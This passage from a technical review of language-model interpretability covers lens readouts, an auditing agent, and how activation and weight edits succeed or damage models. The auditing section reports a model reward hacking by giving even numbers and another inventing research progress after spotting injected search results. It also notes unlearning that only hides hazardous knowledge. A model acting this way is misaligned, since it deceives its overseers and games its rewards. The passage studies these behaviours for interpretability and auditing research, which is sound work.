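Guessing would score 0.5. Nonlinear probes and other training settings raised the J-space score to 0.645 at best, still below the score for the random directions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the random directions stay the same for every sentence while the 16 J-lens vectors change, and that change may keep a probe from finding a consistent pattern.

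The probes' near-perfect scores did not carry over to people absent from training. When Dawlah and colleagues tested the probes on a new pair of people, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance for every part of the activation. At the person's own token, the whole activation scored 0.594 to 0.644 on new pairs, and the J-space part scored 0.510 to 0.524. So at that token the model holds some information about roles that applies to new people, but the probes could hardly find it in the J-space.

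The second experiment tried to change the roles. After each sentence, the model answered a question such as "Who treated someone?" In one group of sentences about a doctor and a lawyer, the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" averaged 8.56 when the doctor gave the treatment and −1.69 when the doctor received it, a gap of 10.25. An edit that changes who the model takes to be treating whom should narrow this gap, while an edit that only makes "doctor" more likely would raise both averages without changing the gap.

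Dawlah and colleagues pushed the activation along a direction for each person in the sentence and, as a control, along the direction for someone not in it. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the largest push moved the answers by 1.255 log-odds on average but widened the gap by only 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the control. Results on the other models were also indistinguishable from the controls.

This is weak evidence that the J-space lacks roles. The direction came from the average effect on the score of the person's name, over sentences with the person in either role, so it may represent little more than a tendency to answer "doctor". The editing method also failed a separate check, in which swapping one person for another along J-lens directions changed the probability of the new name by at most 0.0048, below the study's threshold of 0.05. Dawlah and colleagues edited a single layer, whereas Gurnee and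 colleagues usually edited a range of layers.

In the third experiment, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at the person's token. They then compared how much this hurt the model's performance on questions about roles and on questions about which person fitted a professional description. The last two columns give the share of the model's margin lost on the role questions minus the share lost on the description questions.

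| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Extra loss, J-lens vectors | Extra loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

The damage on Gemma-3-27B-IT was specific to roles and recurred with three versions of the lens, including the R-lens. The same edit had almost no effect on any model when made at the end of the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues count Gemma-3-12B as showing no role-specific damage, because the two kinds of question were not equally difficult for that model. But its extra loss was 0.273, so it seems safer to call the result unresolved.

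On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the J-space part matters for answering questions about roles even though a probe could hardly read roles from it. The cause is unclear, because this model differs from the others in its training and from Gemma-3-12B also in size. The decoding results matter most for someone reading the lens, because finding "user", "model" and "deceive" in a list would not show who is deceiving whom.

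### Giving the readouts to an auditing agent

One way to compare readouts is to see whether they help an investigator find out what a model was doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 six transcripts and 18 claims about the audited model's hidden reasoning. The agent could request readouts at any token. In three versions of the test, the readouts came from the J-lens, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) respectively. The J-lens returned 25 words from layer 71. A judge scored the agent out of ten on each claim, with half the points for the right conclusion and half for the evidence. Scores were averaged over ten runs per claim.

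The agent with the J-lens did modestly better than the one with sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one. It roughly matched the agent with NLAs on four of the six transcripts, but not on the other two:

| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives an even number after a user asks for an odd one, because even numbers earn a reward | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| The model answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

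On the first, the J-lens showed words such as "reward" and "contestant", but the agent found them too vague to show that the model suspected it was being tested. Such vagueness is to be expected from a list that doesn't show how its words relate.

The correct answers came from earlier findings made with NLAs, which gives NLAs an advantage, especially since their descriptions can contain false details. The agent also had some readout in all three versions, so the scores don't show how much it could have inferred from the transcripts alone. In the forum test, word counts had done nearly as well as the J-lens without using any activations.

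Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for producing hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. In one case that impressed Nanda, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. At a token in the search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Without this readout, Nanda would not have suspected that the model took the results for a prompt injection, meaning instructions or false information planted to manipulate it.

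The Russian transcript shows why such hypotheses need another test. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions, and the agent rejected the claim. The J-lens may have failed to detect the concept, or the NLA's description may have been wrong. To help decide between these explanations, one could remove a separately estimated direction for "Russian" from those early tokens and check whether the model still replied in Russian.

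## How well edits work and what else they disturb

Suppose someone removes the direction for "Russian" from the early tokens of that message, and the model now replies in English. The concept may have caused the Russian reply. Or the edit may have garbled the model's reading of the message, or any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

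### Success, damage and specificity

The success rate is the share of runs in which an edit produces the intended change, such as "6" in place of "8". Damage is anything the edit makes worse, including the text's coherence (its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt) and abilities unrelated to the edit. Specificity compares the edit with a change of equal length in a random direction.

These invented figures show what happens when someone pushes a model towards "yoga" and collects 100 replies to a question about its weekend:

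| Edit | Replies that mention yoga | Replies that make sense | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Moderate push towards "yoga" | 60 | 90 | 54 |
| Strong push towards "yoga" | 99 | 8 | 7 |
| Moderate random push | 1 | 95 | 1 |
| Strong random push | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The strong push scores far higher on success alone, although nearly all its replies are useless. The random pushes show that the mentions of yoga come from the chosen direction and that most of the damage comes from the size of the push. This control matters even more when the predicted effect is a failure, such as a wrong answer after an ablation, because almost any large disturbance can make a model fail.

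One way to stop a strong edit from winning on success alone is to combine the measures. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, had a language model grade each reply from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept ($C$), answering the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). They then took the harmonic mean, an approach they adopted from an earlier benchmark:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

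The score $O$ is 0 if any grade is 0. A reply that only repeats "yoga" might get grades of 2, 0 and 0, so its score is 0, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.67. A fluent, relevant reply that hints at yoga gets 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5.

Yang and colleagues also used another random control, in which they shuffled the examples that did and didn't express the concept, then computed a difference of means as usual. The resulting direction has no link to the concept but still reflects how activations vary. It is therefore a tougher comparison than a direction drawn at random, which may barely affect the later layers.

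The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when each of the model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons is pushed up or down. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9 percent) contained a claim to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron up produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus." A researcher who tries enough arbitrary neurons will find some with this effect, so a striking reply is poor evidence of what the neuron normally does.

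The pushes started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual-stream vector. When a reply was incoherent, the experimenters retried up to three times at lower strengths. They needed about 1.9 million replies, so at least 38 percent of the first attempts were incoherent. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned the labels, and no human has checked them.

### An early comparison of editing tools

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared several of the reading methods as editing tools. They described each as an encoder $f$, which turns an activation into readable features, and a decoder $g$, which turns the features back into an activation:

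$$z = f(h), \qquad z' = \text{Edit}(z), \qquad \tilde{h} = g(z')$$

A sparse autoencoder has both an encoder and a decoder. The logit lens has only an encoder, the unembedding, so Bhalla and colleagues used its pseudoinverse as the decoder. They did the same for the tuned lens after including its learned correction. To strengthen "yoga", they set its score to a multiple of the highest score already present. For probes and steering vectors, they added a multiple of the direction to the activation.

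An edit strength of 2 means something different for each method, so they compared edits by relative size:

$$\frac{\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The study tested ten topics, such as coffee, snow and San Francisco, with 210 open-ended prompts on GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b. An edit succeeded if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

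The two lenses generally had the highest success rates for edits of a given size, except on Gemma2-2b, where ReFT-r1, a method that trains its directions for steering, did better. When coherence stayed within one point of the unedited model's average, the lenses succeeded about 50 to 60 percent of the time. Asking the model to talk about the topic balanced success and coherence better than any of the edits.

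When edits were too strong, every method produced repetitive text. The lenses produced repetitions of "yoga", while a steering vector for yoga produced "initially initially initially". A check for the word "yoga" would count the lens output as a success and the steering output as a failure, although neither is usable. A moderate edit with an autoencoder produced a sentence about seeing "a yoga class in a tree", which is grammatical but a strange answer to a question about wildlife.

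The test suited the lenses, because each topic was a word or short phrase and an edit succeeded if the model printed it. When Bhalla and colleagues tested religious references, gendered language and writing in French, no editing method did consistently well, and prompting was generally better. They couldn't use the logit lens for French because they found no set of tokens to represent it.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that the autoencoder's edits were nearly at right angles to the lenses' edits for the same topic, even when both worked. They suggest that autoencoders tend to capture what the text has already mentioned, while lenses tend to capture what comes next. Whatever the reason, several unrelated directions can produce the same word, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

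### Newer comparisons

Steering methods have improved since then, but their side effects remain. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for up to 500 concepts. Besides coherence, they measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. For each measure, they subtracted the edited model's score from the original model's, so a positive difference means the edit did damage.

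No activation edit expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method without causing more damage overall. On the larger model, for example, a method called A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. For most methods, stronger edits were more successful but did more damage. Methods that train their directions tended to balance success and damage better than those that compute them from averages.

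*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reported a more favourable result for A-PSR, which beat prompting on an earlier benchmark that combined concept expression, relevance and fluency. But on the 2-billion-parameter model, the gain came with noticeably less relevant answers. The two studies are compatible, because whether A-PSR beats prompting depends on how much relevance one will give up for a stronger effect.

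Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer edits at layer 20 in both models. That layer is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one, so comparing the models can't separate the effect of size from the effect of relative depth. Changing the language of the prompts increased the damage, though the edits often still worked. An edit that seems to do little damage on the prompts used to tune it may do more on other prompts.

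An edit can badly damage an unrelated ability even when it is designed to apply only where needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an honesty edit that applies only to tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the edit changed text that needed no correction, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, dropped by 16 points. The same method largely preserved abilities when it steered towards compassion.

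Single neurons now seem more useful for editing than their reputation suggested. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) steered open models with the fixed vector that a neuron writes. Either a Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons, using automated descriptions, J-lens readouts and the passages that activate each neuron most. This steering worked about as well as trained methods, without any training or labelled examples. But a strong push along a neuron's vector can have an effect that the neuron never has at its normal activity, so these results don't mean that one neuron holds the whole concept.

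Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested the J-lens. Its swaps changed the answer on most two-hop prompts in the Claude models, but those answers are short, so there is little text to damage. Makwana (2026) informally tested open-ended replies from Qwen3-1.7B in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*. Steering vectors built from a few concept words worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capitals, but were brittle and tended to cause hallucinations for behaviours that a few words can't capture.

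Prompting is thus the method to beat for controlling a model, but it is less useful for tracing a hidden step. No prompt can replace the model's intermediate "spider" with "ant" while leaving the description of a web-spinning animal unchanged, so edits are still useful as experiments even if prompting gives better control. Damage to the rest of the computation still matters in these experiments, because the damage, rather than the replaced concept, may be what changes the answer.

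### Activations the model would never produce

An edit can combine values that are each ordinary but never occur together. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exhaustively copying coordinates eventually produces activations outside almost any natural range. It also finds that three methods in use shift activations away from natural ones: difference-of-means edits, sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search.

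Leaving the range is sometimes harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps the added vector $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. The danger is that the edit switches on a part of the network that is normally silent, as the subspace patch did in the three-unit network. Grant and colleagues show that a plain difference of means can do this too. Their example has four inputs and three units:

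$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it should turn a B into an A:

| Activation | Values | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
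|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works entirely through $u_3$, which is 0 for every natural activation, so we can't learn from it how the network normally recognises an A.

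Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and trying again. In the example this gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and the answer returns to "B", which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. The example doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the new point is the average of the two natural As, and the network doesn't recognise even that average as an A. The check also cancels the second edit, which worked through $u_1$, a unit that natural As do use. Grant and colleagues also recommend looking directly for units that an edit activates but natural inputs never do, which seems more reliable here.

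A researcher who trains an edit can penalise it for producing unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues average natural activations that have the intended properties and penalise the edited activation's distance from this average. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. On synthetic data, training only to minimise this distance cut the gap between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and success was about 99.9 percent, compared with 99.7.

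Edits that stayed closer to the natural range also transferred better to synthetic classes left out of training. Staying closer to that range doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, however. In an extension of the example, the first edit gives "A" in some contexts but a third class in others, at context values where no natural activation would give that class. Grant and colleagues therefore also recommend repeating an edit in several contexts.

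### Later components that make up for a loss

Removing a component can understate its importance if other components respond. Suppose A contributes 3 to the score of "8" over "6", and a later component, B, contributes 1 but raises this to 3 whenever A is missing:

| Change | A | B | Total | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Remove A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove A, hold B at its normal value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
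| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing A alone makes it look a third as important as it is. Holding later components at their values from the unedited run lets us measure A's own contribution. Removing several components at once shows how much the model depends on them together.

The later loops of Ouro, the looped transformer, apparently made up for a single missing concept in this way. Factual recall in ordinary transformers is similarly resilient. In the first part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until an experimenter changes many neurons, most of which carry ideas connected with the fact.

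Removing a component can leave a model's answer unchanged even if no other component responds to the loss. If ten neurons each supply part of "Paris" and half of them would be enough, removing one doesn't change the answer, even though the other nine behave as before. Comparing the remaining components' outputs before and after the edit distinguishes this redundancy from compensation, in which those outputs change. The remedy depends on which one is present, because holding later components fixed exposes compensation but does nothing about redundancy.

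### Directions that are slightly wrong

An edit along a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the concept in place and adds something unrelated, and this can happen even when the direction detects the concept well. Every probe that Bhalla and colleagues trained classified its training and test sentences perfectly, yet edits along the probes had to be much larger than edits with the lenses to succeed reasonably often. The researchers attribute this to accidental patterns in the 200 pairs of example sentences, which a probe can use as easily as the concept itself.

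Inaccurate labels can also make autoencoder edits unreliable. One feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans instead, so editing it only sometimes increased mentions of coffee. Autoencoders also introduce an error if the researcher replaces the original activation with the decoded one, because decoding the features doesn't reproduce the original exactly. Adding only the change in the chosen feature to the original activation avoids this error.

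Researchers can check whether an edit left any of a concept behind by training a new probe on the edited activations. They can improve the direction used for the edit by training it to produce the desired effect instead of computing it from averages. Training gave better results in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but it may find a direction that produces the effect without representing anything in particular.

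In an extreme case, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. If a direction always stood for one concept, adding it more strongly should strengthen that concept, and adding two directions together should combine their concepts.

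Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so the result doesn't show that J-lens vectors or differences of means behave this way. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Still, the result means that testing an edit at one strength doesn't establish how it behaves at another, and that an edit combining several directions must be tested separately.

### Locating a fact and rewriting it

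The edits described so far last for one run, but changing the model's weights makes an edit permanent. ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer. They chose the layer using causal tracing, which is meant to find where the model stores the fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layer where such edits work best is largely unrelated to the layer causal tracing picks out.

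The traced layer isn't even stable for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three phrasings:

| Phrasing | Layer with the largest traced effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

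This example covers only one fact, and the phrasings differ in how strongly they call for a city as the answer. Still, an editor that must choose one layer would choose three different layers depending on the phrasing.

Later work suggests that the mismatch depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that write by filling in masked tokens instead of working from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between traced effects and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers past the point where the traced effects had faded. Two other methods of locating the fact agreed with causal tracing in both models, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream.

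Some editing methods, including *Moir* (2026), still choose layers by causal tracing, and this can help slightly. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3. Edits succeeded 94.77 percent of the time in the last three layers, 95.22 percent in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.00 percent in layers chosen separately for each input. The scores differed more on a finer-grained test of generalisation, at 70.90, 75.01 and 76.25 respectively. But choosing layers separately for each input did worst on the standard tests of generalisation and of whether edits leave other knowledge unchanged.

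An edit can work at layers that tracing doesn't identify, because tracing identifies activations that can restore the original answer, while an edit has to be made where a new answer can reach the output and outweigh the old one. Suppose layers 12 to 16 add "Paris" to the residual stream, and attention at layer 25 copies it to the last token. A change at layer 20 can still add enough "Rome" to outweigh "Paris", even though layer 20 had no part in recalling "Paris".

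A simple weight edit also turns out to be a kind of steering. Let $o$ be the input to a weight matrix $W$, and add to $W$ the product of two vectors, $b a^\top$:

$$(W + b a^\top)\,o = W o + (a \cdot o)\,b$$

The new weights add the fixed direction $b$ to each activation, multiplied by the dot product of the input and $a$. With $a = (1, 0)$, an input of $(3, 2)$ adds $3b$, and an input of $(0, 2)$ adds nothing.

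GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B much better at mathematics by rewriting some of its weights, largely because the edit made the model repeat itself less. ZhiW (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the activation. Training the vector that sets this strength, $a$ in the formula, can improve the result further.

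Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used this equivalence to ask whether a successful edit shows where a model represents something. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They used probes to find the 16 heads from which truthfulness was easiest to decode. Adding a difference of means at those heads made answers more truthful and kept them informative, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This would usually count as strong evidence that the 16 heads are special.

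Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edit at the probe-selected heads worked about as well as one trained across all heads, and the edit at the random heads often did too. When they tested 24 heads one at a time, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The earlier difference apparently came from weak edits at the random heads. A fair comparison between locations therefore requires the best edit at each location, not only a random direction at the favoured one.

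Many parts of a model could influence a tendency as broad as truthfulness, so the result may not carry over to a step as specific as "spider". The strength of the evidence also depends on how the researcher obtained the direction. An edit trained to produce "6" could succeed almost anywhere in the model, because training can result in any change that leads to that answer. A J-lens vector for "ant" is computed from other prompts and not fitted to the question about legs, so if an edit using it produces "6", that is better evidence that the model looked up how many legs an ant has.

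Lasting edits can also seem to remove information that is still in the weights. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods lowered the models' scores but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.
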